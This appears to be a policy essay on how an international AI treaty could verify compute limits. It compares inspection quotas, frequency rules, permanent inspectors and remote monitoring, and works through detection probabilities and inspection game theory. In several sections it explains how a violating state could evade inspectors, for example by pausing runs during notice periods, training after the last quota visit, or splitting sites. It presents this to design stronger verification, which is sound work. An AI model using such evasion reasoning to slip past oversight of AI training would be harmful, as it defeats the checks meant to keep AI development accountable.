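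The IAEA has precedents for treating separate places as one. INFCIRC/153 allows it to combine accounting areas at distinct sites when this is consistent with its verification requirements. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA also notes that some older agreements refer to "a complex of facilities considered as a unit" for reporting transfers of material. Both provisions concern bookkeeping, so they show that an inspectorate can work with grouped sites, but not that a state would accept more visits because its sites were grouped.

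It is also unclear when two data centers should count as "linked". Common ownership is simple to check, but it would group sites that never exchange data, and a state that wanted to cheat could use several companies. A fast network connection is a better sign that sites could train a model together. But researchers are reducing the amount of data that distributed training has to send between sites, for example by synchronising sites less often, so a threshold for network speed might need frequent revision. It would make sense to let the inspectorate decide which sites belong together, as the IAEA does with its accounting areas.

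A second reply is to use low thresholds, so that splitting a site does not take it out of the schedule. The cost depends on how many more sites this brings in. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, and Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above that level. Above 1,000 H100-equivalents, or one megawatt, the number is between 1,325 and 30,000. Above a tenth of a megawatt, it is 10,000 to 30,000.

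The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An AI inspectorate that visited every data center above a tenth of a megawatt once a year would need to make three to ten times as many visits. The actual number would be much lower, because the data center counts behind this range include facilities of every kind, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI accounts for less than a fifth of the industry's power use. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents looks manageable for an organisation of the IAEA's size, but a threshold of 100 may not be unless states first move their chips into fewer places, as the draft treaty would require.

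Thresholds would also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, the threshold for a large site would have to fall from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 11,000 within two years to cover the same capabilities. A treaty that also restricted AI research might slow this down. The need to update thresholds weakens the claim that a frequency rule needs no renegotiation, because the tiers would have to be revised even though the number of visits adjusts automatically. Drafters could let a technical body move the thresholds. INFCIRC/153 has a similar provision, which lets the IAEA and a state agree to amend the maximums if the agency's board considers the change reasonable.

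The last reply is to base the total number of visits on all the chips that a state declares. At one visit a year for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, State A would receive 185 visits and State B 34, almost exactly what the 12-4-1 schedule gives them. Splitting or merging sites would not change these totals, and states could calculate them without agreeing on what a campus is. This method needs a complete count of each state's chips, but a serious treaty would need that anyway. It also would not guarantee visits to any particular site unless drafters added a minimum for large ones. That minimum would still depend on how a site is defined, but an error in the definition would do less harm.

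The IAEA has also moved from focusing on individual facilities towards considering the country as a whole. In describing the current edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2022) notes a greater emphasis on "State as a whole" considerations since the 2001 edition. A team at the agency now evaluates all the relevant information about a state, analyses how the state could acquire material for a weapon and prepares an annual inspection plan for it. An AI inspectorate could plan its visits in the same way, by working out how each state might assemble enough chips for a forbidden training run, whether in one building or across many.

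## The case for combining the rules or monitoring continuously

A treaty can limit both the visits to each data center and the total visits to a country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does this for much of the chemical industry. Some argue instead that drafters should worry less about the number of visits, because even with frequent visits, inspectors would not know what the chips do in between. They would monitor data centers continuously and use visits to support the monitoring.

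### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sorts industrial plants by what they make or use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry uses in fairly small amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon but industry also makes in bulk. Another class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

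| Type of plant site | Most visits per site per year | Most visits per state per year | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 2 | No limit | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 2 | 3 plus 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 2 | Shares the Schedule 3 limit | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The state limit covers Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites together. A state that declares 100 of these sites accepts up to eight inspections a year, and the limit rises to a maximum of 20 at 340 sites. Challenge inspections do not count toward either the state limit or the site limit. The site limit is looser than it appears because the Chemical Weapons Convention applies it separately to each class of plant. On a literal reading, a site with all three classes could receive six inspections a year.

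India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tabulates inspections by class of site. If the table's columns follow the order in which it lists the classes, India received 20 inspections under the shared state limit in both 2014 and 2017, and never more than 20 in any year from 2011 to November 2024. India's total across all classes reached 27 in 2013 because the limit did not cover seven inspections of Schedule 2 sites and one of a Schedule 1 site. For 20 inspections to be permissible, India must have declared at least 340 sites in the two limited classes, so an average site in those classes could expect a visit about once every 17 years at best.

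The argument for having both limits is that the company and the government would each know the most visits they will have to accept. With only a national quota of 18, inspectors could make all 18 visits to one company's data center. With only a per-site limit, the company would know its maximum, but a government with hundreds of sites might face hundreds of visits.

Random selection can also make routine visits less accusatory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate selects Schedule 3 sites at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. For other organic chemical plants, member states' proposals can also influence the weights.

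For Schedule 2 sites, the convention comes closer to a frequency rule. Each site above a certain size gets an initial inspection, during which inspectors assess its risk by considering the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily it could switch to making weapons. The state and the inspectorate then normally have 90 days to conclude an agreement that specifies how often inspectors will return, up to twice a year.

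The criterion about switching would apply well to AI. If an operator divided a data center into small pods with slow links between them, converting it to large-scale training would take physical work, so the site could reasonably get fewer visits. This would reward operators for building data centers that are easy to verify, which a rule based only on size does not do. However, State A would have to negotiate up to 60 separate agreements, each of which might need revision when the operator installed new chips.

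### The formula in the two invented states

If the convention's state limit applied to every declared data center, it would allow 6 visits a year in State A and 3.6 in State B, before rounding. Coverage would be 0.1 in State A and 0.3 in State B, so sites in State A would be visited once every ten years on average.

Random selection would make this worse unless drafters adjusted the weights. If inspectors drew six of State A's 60 sites with equal odds, they would have a 52 percent chance of visiting none of the six large ones that year. The draw would have to favour sites with more capacity. It should probably also drop the weight for geographical balance, because the United States and China do most frontier AI development and spreading visits evenly around the world would send too many inspectors elsewhere.

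A better adaptation would treat large data centers like Schedule 2 sites, outside the state limit, and apply the formula only to the medium and small ones:

| Rule | Most visits per year in State A | Most visits per year in State B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for all sites | 6 | 3.6 |
| 2 visits to each large site, formula for the rest | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| 12 visits to each large site, formula for the rest | 77.7 | 15.6 |

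With the convention's maximum of two visits per site, State A would get almost exactly the 18 visits a year that New START allowed. Raising that maximum to 12 would allow monthly visits to the six large sites with less than half of the 180 visits in the 12-4-1 schedule. The total is lower because State A's other 54 sites would share fewer than six visits a year, although their operators could not know which sites would be visited.

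All of these numbers are maximums, as in INFCIRC/153, so a data center treaty that copied them would still need to set a minimum for each large site.

The convention's notice periods are a bigger problem. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples, and removing every trace of a banned chemical within five days would be difficult. A data center operator given the same 120 hours could stop a training run in minutes, move the model elsewhere and have the cluster serving customers when the inspectors arrived. To check what the chips compute, a combined rule would need much shorter notice and reliable records.

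### Permanent inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Article VII requires states to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and the agreement has no schedule of routine visits. Verification could involve inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, or mechanisms on the chips themselves. Operators might also have to declare the work their chips did, and the inspectorate could rerun some of it to check.

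The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to report those above 10^22 FLOP in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center, would have to approve each reported run in writing before it started. Because each reported run would require a visit, a treaty could hardly limit visits without also limiting permitted training.

The draft's commentary gives two American precedents for a permanent government presence at commercial sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. Meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

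Under the meat rule, work stops when the inspectors are absent, and drafters could usefully copy this. Article VII of MIRI's draft has a similar default, since the operator has to switch off a group of chips if the inspectorate decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about them. Russia kept its missiles when it barred New START inspectors in 2022, but a state that expelled inspectors under MIRI's draft would lose the right to use its AI chips, which would be a strong reason to readmit the inspectors. Somebody would still have to confirm that the chips were off, but a large data center that draws almost no power is much easier to recognise from a distance than one that is training a prohibited model.

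The two precedents are poor evidence of what rival governments would accept. A federal meat inspector works for the government whose laws the plant has to obey, whereas a Chinese inspector in an American data center would work for a rival government. The meat inspector can also see what is happening to the animals, while racks of chips look much the same whatever they are computing.

The INF Treaty is a better precedent because two hostile governments accepted each other's resident inspectors. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

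But they accepted inspectors outside the gate. MIRI's commentary notes that the inspectors could weigh vehicles and x-ray some, but could not go inside the trucks or the factory. This worked because the treaty banned a large object that had to leave by road. Inspectors at a similar post at a data center could watch for chips arriving or leaving, which could replace many of the visits needed for a chip count. They would learn little about training, because a finished model can leave through a cable or on a small drive.

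The staff needed depends on what "continuous" means. Two resident inspectors at each of State A's 60 data centers would require 120 people. If the treaty required an inspector on duty at all hours, each site would need about five people, or 300 in total. By comparison, if four inspectors spent two days on each of the 180 visits in the 12-4-1 schedule, the work would take about seven full-time inspectors, not counting travel. A treaty could keep permanent inspectors only at the six large sites, which would take 12 people, or 30 for cover at all hours. That seems affordable for sites that cost billions of dollars to build, but the other 54 sites would still depend on a quota or a frequency rule.

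### A cap of 20 challenge inspections

MIRI's draft uses a quota only for challenge inspections, which Article X limits to 20 a year in each country. A quota makes sense there because a state has more reason to fear repeated accusations than scheduled visits that everyone else also receives.

The voting rules make the limit on challenge inspections less important than it looks. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, must unanimously approve each challenge inspection and any change to the limit. Either country could therefore block every challenge inspection of its own data centers even without the limit. The limit would matter more for countries without a seat on the council, and the two members could raise it without those countries' consent.

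*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same cap of 20 but a different council. The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, and no single government could protect itself with a veto. Under Article X, a majority could also change the cap.

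The drawback is that the cap becomes much less reliable. A state might join expecting to host at most 20 challenge inspections a year, then find that eight other governments had voted to raise the cap to 40. Drafters could compromise by letting the council raise the cap only up to a fixed maximum written into the treaty.

The annotated draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study, so neither text should count as evidence that 20 is the right cap. It also requires continuous on-site verification at declared data centers. In both drafts, challenge inspections therefore supplement permanent monitoring, and a treaty that used the cap of 20 for routine visits would be applying a limit designed for challenge inspections.

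### Remote monitoring before visits

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely less on inspectors at data centers. Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and drew on a database of inspection and monitoring provisions in 33 arms-control treaties. They found that international inspectorates had used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests, for example, has a worldwide network of 337 facilities.

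Their AI equivalent has three layers. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as measurements volunteered by operators. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and any site when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked. Finally, some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The authors want this because states have historically been reluctant to demand challenge inspections of countries with powerful allies.

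This approach is appealing because inspectors would go where they had a reason to go. State A's 36 small data centers might need hardly any visits in a normal year, and a suspicious one could get several. A fixed quota also lets inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would have no monitoring data to guide them.

It is less clear that inspectors could learn what they needed from the data. A seismic network detects explosions, which are rare and have few innocent explanations, whereas high power use is normal at an AI data center. Chip export and electricity records could help reveal an undeclared site, or a declared one with far more chips than its owner admitted, but they would rarely distinguish forbidden training from heavy permitted use. Voluntary measurements would be least useful for monitoring the states of greatest concern.

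Automatic triggers also need a threshold, which would determine the number of visits almost as directly as a quota does. Suppose software checked each of State A's 60 data centers once a day, or 21,900 times a year in total. If one check in a thousand produced a false alarm, State A would receive about 22 unnecessary challenge inspections a year even if it fully complied with the treaty. At one in a hundred, it would receive 219. To limit false alarms to six a year, the software could produce only one per site per decade.

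Governments would therefore bargain over the sensitivity of the software, much as Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over three inspections or seven. They might find this easier, because engineers could test the false-alarm rate on working data centers. But a host would probably still want a cap on automatic inspections in case the software performed badly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers, and they propose no number of routine visits for the largest sites.

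They also expect staffing to be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Interpreting anomalies might require such engineers, though counting chips and checking seals would not.

### The missing technology

Permanent on-site monitoring and remote monitoring both eventually depend on devices that can show what chips are doing without exposing the operator's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six possible layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use.

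Under the sensor method, an operator first declares every job that its chips ran. Power meters give an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did in total. The inspectorate then reruns parts of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust and checks that the results match. If the declared jobs are genuine and add up to the measured total, the chips had no time left for a secret training run.

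For a large data center, the measurements would have to be very accurate. If the estimate for a site with 200,000 H100-equivalents could be wrong by 5 percent, a secret job using 10,000 of them could go undetected. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft.

The working paper lists many other unsolved problems. Researchers would have to develop tests for data and code that an operator had designed to fool the re-running process. Engineers would have to find or design suitable sensors and network taps, and develop enclosures that nobody could open undetected. The authors concluded that it would probably remain possible to circumvent all three hardware layers until this work had made substantial progress. They based their analysis on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and RAND had not yet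 put the paper through formal peer review. They considered only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system might not catch much shorter training runs.

The remaining three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using these with relatively little preparation. Their effectiveness is uncertain, because a government that broke the treaty would choose loyal people to do the work and might need only a few.

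MIRI similarly warns in its commentary that chip owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring technology. Until better methods were available, inspectors would have to stay on site or operators would have to switch their chips off. Based on a 2024 study by other researchers, MIRI thinks on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state would take perhaps two to five years to develop, plus time to manufacture new chips or modify old ones. It found no significant progress in the year after that study.

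A treaty that took effect soon could have permanent inspectors, cameras, seals and slow network links, but it could not yet rely on machines to report what the chips had computed. This weakens the argument that continuous monitoring makes the number of visits unimportant. Inspectors would have to install the equipment, repair it and check that nobody had connected extra chips outside its view. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and still sends people to nuclear sites thousands of times a year. Drafters would be wise to exempt repair visits from any quota, because otherwise a host could use up the inspectorate's visits by letting the cameras fail.

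### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies have promised something like continuous presence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment.

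The pledges are modest evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier AI company without making its business impossible. The evidence would be stronger once evaluators had worked there for a year and it was known what they had been allowed to see. A treaty would also require knowing how many chips a company's data centers held, as well as what its models could do, and an evaluator in the company's offices could not confirm the number of chips.

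American companies' promises to admit evaluators are weak evidence of what rival states would accept. A company can refuse evaluators it distrusts and can change its mind later. Under a treaty, the visitors might report to a foreign government, and the host could not send them away without breaking the treaty. The companies' promises also don't show what Beijing would allow in Chinese data centers.

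Article IX of MIRI's draft, which governments would have to agree to, suggests that the United States and China could each provide auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research groups. This could mean that Anthropic or OpenAI would host an auditor sent by the Chinese government, which neither company has promised to do.

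## Catching a training run while it is under way

Permanent inspectors could watch a training run from start to finish. Visiting inspectors have to arrive while it is under way or rely on stored logs afterwards. If they have no logs and a visit reveals only what the chips are doing that day, the chance of catching a forbidden run depends on how long it lasts, how many visits the site gets, and whether the operator can predict the visits.

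### How long training runs last

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and gets rewards for good answers. The two stages can differ greatly in length.

The research organisation Epoch AI has collected training times for well over a hundred notable models. GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100, Llama 3.1-405B took 89, and Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. The newest entry, LG's EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, took 133 days although it used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. A long run can therefore mean that the developer had few chips, not that the model was large.

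Training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because beyond that length a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Developers could then keep increasing the size of their runs by using more chips. A government breaking a treaty would have another reason to use more chips, since a shorter run is harder to catch.

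In a 2026 example from a much smaller company, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a pre-training run that took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The company told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two to three months on older Hopper chips such as the H100. Newer chips can therefore shorten a run by half or more, even if the developer uses no more of them.

Reinforcement learning can be much quicker. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, using 512 H800 chips. Monthly visits could easily have missed either run. But these runs may be poor guides to current practice, because Arcee AI wrote that its competitors' reinforcement learning runs go on "for months at a time". It gave no figures for them, so the safest conclusion is that this stage can take anywhere from a few days to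 several months.

The short DeepSeek runs also show that drafters of a FLOP limit would have to decide whether a few days of reinforcement learning on an existing model count as a new run or as the end of an old one. Even at full speed, 512 chips could have performed only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 198 hours, well below the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the total for R1 at about 4 × 10^24, most of which went into the model that DeepSeek started from.

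### How the limit affects the length of a run

A run only has to exceed the treaty's compute limit to be forbidden, so a strict limit means inspectors must look for short runs. If an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and the operator uses 40 percent of that, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The run's duration in seconds is its size in FLOP divided by the combined rate of all the chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.9 days on 10,000 chips. The table gives the duration for different sizes of run and site, including the three site sizes in the invented states.

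| Size of run | 3,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 9.6 days | 2.9 days | 23 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 96 days | 29 days | 9.6 days | 35 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 years | 289 days | 96 days | 14 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 years | 4 years | 1.3 years | 72 days |

If a treaty allowed everything up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, a violator with one large site would need more than two months to exceed the limit. Under the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft, it would need only a few hours. The draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a large site could finish one in about two minutes. No plausible number of visits would catch such a run in progress, which helps explain why the draft relies on continuous verification.

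These durations are probably too short, because developers struggle to use 200,000 chips efficiently on a small run, and many fall below 40 percent utilisation even on large ones. *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian news report from Bug.hr, cites The Information's figure of about 11 percent utilisation at the Colossus data center, compared with 40 percent at rival companies. At 11 percent, the 3.5-hour run would take almost 13 hours and the 72-day run would take 263 days.

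Trinity Large's training run may also have taken longer than the 40 percent assumption implies. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), multiplied by the number of tokens. With 13 billion such parameters and 17 trillion tokens, Trinity Large used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over MIRI's limit. Under the 40 percent assumption, that would take 19 days on 2,048 H100s. Arcee estimated two to three months on Hopper chips, which is three to five times as long if it assumed the same number of chips.

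Drafters should still plan for 40 percent, because some companies achieve it and a government that wanted to avoid inspectors would try hard to match them.

### The chance that a visit falls within a run

If a run lasts L days and inspectors choose one day of the year at random, the chance that they arrive during the run is L/365. The chance that they miss it is 1 − L/365. With n visits on independently chosen days, they miss it every time with probability (1 − L/365)^n, so the chance that at least one visit falls within the run is:

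1 − (1 − L/365)^n

For a 60-day run at a site that gets 12 visits a year, this comes to 88 percent. The number of visits needed rises quickly as runs get shorter:

| Length of run | Chance of catching it with 12 visits a year | Visits a year for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 97% | 9 |
| 60 days | 88% | 13 |
| 30 days | 64% | 27 |
| 10 days | 28% | 83 |
| 3 days | 9% | 279 |

By the last row, an inspectorate would do better to rent an office at the site.

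The formula overstates the chance of catching a run if the operator has warning and can pause the run before inspectors arrive, or if inspectors sometimes fail to recognise a forbidden run when they see one. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance of catching a 60-day run with 12 visits would fall from 88 to 64 percent.

### Comparing equal numbers of visits

This formula makes a national quota look hopeless if inspectors choose sites at random. Suppose State A has a quota of 18 visits a year for its 60 declared data centers. Each visit has a one in 60 chance of reaching the site with the forbidden run, and a 60 in 365 chance of coming while the run is under way. Over 18 visits, the chance of catching the run is 4.8 percent. Under a frequency rule that sends inspectors to a large site every month, the chance of catching a run there is 88 percent.

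But this comparison is unfair to the quota, because the 12-4-1 schedule gives State A ten times as many visits. A quota of 180 visits, distributed in the same way, would have exactly the same chance of catching the run. The table separates the number of visits from their allocation, for a 60-day run at a single site in State A:

| Visits per year and how inspectors use them | Run at a large site | Run at a medium site | Run at a small site |
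|---|---|---|---|
| 18, at random over all 60 sites | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 18, at random in 12-4-1 proportions | 18% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| 18, three to each large site | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 180, at random over all 60 sites | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 180, following the 12-4-1 schedule | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The figures in the table are the same whether the treaty calls its rule a quota or a frequency. An inspectorate that concentrates its 18 visits on the large sites does about as well at those sites as one that makes 180 visits at random, but it ignores the other 54 sites. Ignoring the small sites would be reckless under MIRI's limit, because one of them could complete a forbidden run in ten days. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a small site would need more than two and a half years, and inspectors could reasonably spend most of their time at the large ones.

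*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a theoretical result by Avenhaus and Kilgour that bears on when to concentrate visits. It covers one inspector and two inspected parties. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread effort between the parties. If each adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it.

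The overlap formula favours spreading visits across sites, because each further visit to the same site adds less to the chance of detection. For a 60-day run, the first visit adds 16 percentage points and the twelfth only about two. Large sites still deserve extra visits because they can do more damage. Concentrating visits on fewer sites would make more sense if inspectors needed several visits to learn what was normal at a site.

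Whether these percentages would deter a government depends on what it stands to gain. In a basic model from Kolokoltsov and colleagues, a violator gains l if it escapes detection and loses f if inspectors catch it. With a detection chance of d, violation stops being worthwhile once f/l is at least (1 − d)/d. A penalty of about a seventh of the gain is enough when the detection chance is 88 percent, but at 4.8 percent the penalty would have to be about 20 times the gain. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden model would probably not believe it would face a penalty that large.

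### When the state counts the visits

The calculations so far treat the date of the training run as unrelated to the dates of the visits. But the inspected state knows how many visits it has received, so under a fixed quota it can wait until the inspectors have used the last one and then train with no risk of a visit until the new year.

The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem as a game in the 1960s, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalised it. An inspector has m visits to use over n periods, such as months. Each month, the inspector decides whether to visit and the state decides whether to violate the treaty, neither knowing the other's choice. If a visit and a violation happen in the same month, the inspector catches the violation and the game ends. Otherwise the game continues to the next month, with one fewer visit left if the inspector used one.

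In the simplest version, the state wants to commit one violation. If the state escapes detection, it gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches the violation, the inspector gains b and the state loses b, where b is the penalty factor. If the state complies throughout, neither side gains or loses anything.

Two months and one visit are enough to show the inspector's problem. With a penalty factor of 1, the inspector's payoffs in the first month are:

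| | State complies this month | State violates this month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 in the top left is the inspector's loss from using the visit while the state is complying. The inspector then has no visits left, so the state can safely violate the treaty next month. If the inspector waits and the state complies, the inspector can certainly visit next month, so the state has no safe opportunity to violate it.

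Neither side wants to be predictable. If the inspector visits in the first month with probability p, its expected payoff is −p when the state complies and 2p − 1 when the state violates. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the inspector should visit one time in three, which gives it an expected payoff of −1/3. A higher probability would encourage the state to wait, and a lower one to violate the treaty immediately.

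Von Stengel solves the game for any number of months and visits. For one violation and a penalty factor of 1, its value to the inspector is:

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m months out of n. With 12 months, the value is −55/79 (about −0.70) for two visits and −462/2,510 (about −0.18) for six.

| Visits in 12 months | Value to the inspector | Chance of a visit in the first month |
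|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.29 |
| 6 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| 9 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |

A value of −0.70 means that a state that violates the treaty in the first month has a 15 percent chance of meeting an inspector and an 85 percent chance of escaping (0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70). With six visits, the chances are 41 and 59 percent. The inspector visits a little less often in the first month than it would if visits were spread evenly (41 percent instead of 50 percent with six visits), because it needs to keep some visits for later.

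A harsher penalty improves the value but cannot bring it to zero while there are fewer visits than months, because the state always has some chance of seeing the last visit come early. With two visits and a penalty ten times the gain, the value rises from −0.70 to −0.19.

The state may also want more than one forbidden run. If each success is worth 1 and the state violates the treaty as often as it can, two visits in 12 months leave the inspectorate with an expected loss of about 2.8. If the penalty is proportional to the gain, the best inspection schedule is the same however many violations the state plans, so the inspectorate does not need to know whether it has already missed one.

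Dividing the year into months simplifies this game, and the simplification matters for strict limits. Twelve visits in 12 months give a value of zero only if any visit during a month reveals that month's violation. If a forbidden run takes three days, the year contains about 122 periods, and 12 visits give a value of −0.81. A national quota weakens the inspector further, because an inspector who comes to State A in the right month may still visit the wrong one of its 60 data centers.

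### Committing to a random schedule

In Dresher's game, the inspector gains from catching a violation. Under a treaty, a caught violation would be a bad outcome, although better than an undetected one. Von Stengel therefore also considers a version in which both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation, and finds that the inspector does better if it can commit to a random schedule.

Without a commitment, the inspector has a credibility problem. If it expects the state to comply this month, it would rather save the visit, and the state knows this. The two sides reach a balance only if the state violates the treaty some of the time. Suppose instead that a public lottery decides each month whether a visit takes place, with odds that both sides can check. If the odds leave the state no better off violating now than waiting, it complies for as long as any visits remain. (Strictly speaking,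 the state is indifferent, so the inspector would set the odds very slightly higher.)

Commitment can greatly reduce the inspector's expected loss. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from an undetected one, and the state loses as much when caught as it would have gained undetected. With two visits in 12 months, commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.91 to 0.70. With six, the loss falls from 0.74 to 0.18.

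The remaining loss comes entirely from running out of visits. The state complies until the lottery has used up the last visit, then violates the treaty if the year isn't over. The chance that at least one month is left after the last visit is 70 percent with two visits and 18 percent with six. With a fixed number of visits, commitment therefore works well against cheating only while visits remain.

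### Countdowns under a frequency rule

A frequency rule has the same weakness if it sets a yearly maximum for each site. If a small data center can receive at most three visits a year, its operator is as safe after the third as a country that has used up its quota. In the 12-month game, three visits give the inspector a value of −0.55.

The per-site maximum may be worse for the inspectorate than a national quota. A national quota leaves every site open to inspection until the whole country's visits are used up, whereas with a per-site maximum State A can start a forbidden run at whichever of its 60 sites uses up its visits first. If each of its 36 small sites received exactly one visit a year on a random date, about 18 of them could not be inspected again that year by the end of June. Any of these could then complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten days, months before the next possible visit.

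When the rules set only a minimum number of visits, operators cannot tell which visit will be the last, because inspectors may always come back. But operators will take that possibility seriously only if the inspectorate has the staff to make extra visits and makes them often enough.

Exactly regular visits create a different problem, because operators can plan around them. If inspectors come every 30 days, an operator can start a 20-day run the day after they leave and be certain to escape. Twelve visits a year at random times would catch that run about half the time. The regular visits do better against a 60-day run, which they are certain to find, while the random visits would have an 88 percent chance. A fixed timetable therefore suits a treaty with a high FLOP limit, where any forbidden run would have to last longer than the gap between visits. It fails under a low limit, where an operator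 could finish a forbidden run between visits.

Drafters might try to combine the two by requiring one visit on a random day in each calendar month. This would almost always catch a 60-day run. But if inspectors came on 3 July, the operator would know that they would not return for at least four weeks.

### Removing the countdown

The most direct remedy is to choose visits at random without fixing their number in advance. Each day, a lottery could give every large site a 12 in 365 chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits. Inspectors would still come about once a month on average, but the date of their last visit would not help the operator predict the next. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension of his model but does not solve it. In that version, a treaty would specify an overall frequency and a public method of randomisation instead of a fixed number of visits.

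The host would lose its guaranteed ceiling on visits, which is the main attraction of a quota. A large site averaging 12 visits a year would get between 6 and 18 in about 19 years out of 20, and occasionally more. The variation matters less across a whole country. If State A's draws averaged 180 visits a year, the total would usually fall between about 154 and 206.

A compromise would be to set the cap well above the average number of visits. If the lottery produced 18 visits a year on average and the treaty capped them at 30, the draws would reach the cap in fewer than one year in a hundred. The host would have a firm maximum but could hardly ever wait for the visits to run out. This would be hard to negotiate, because a host that agreed to 18 visits would see a cap of 30 as 12 more. The inspectorate would also have to accept the lottery's results and not treat 30 as its allowance, since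 using every permitted visit would again let the host count down to the last one.

Another possibility is a rolling year, in which the limit applies to any 12-month period instead of resetting each January. Hosts might like this because it prevents the inspectorate from making 18 visits in December and another 18 in January, but it does less for detection. If inspectors used all 18 visits between January and March, the state would still be safe from inspection until the following January. Even if they spread the visits out, each one would become available again exactly a year after they made it, so the state could predict the dates. A rolling year therefore helps detection only if the inspectorate keeps some visits unused.

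Letting inspectors carry unused visits into the next year would make that easier. Under an ordinary quota, unused visits expire on 31 December, so inspectors have a strong reason to use them all by then. If visits carried over, inspectors could keep several in reserve through the end of the year, and the state would face some risk of a visit every day.

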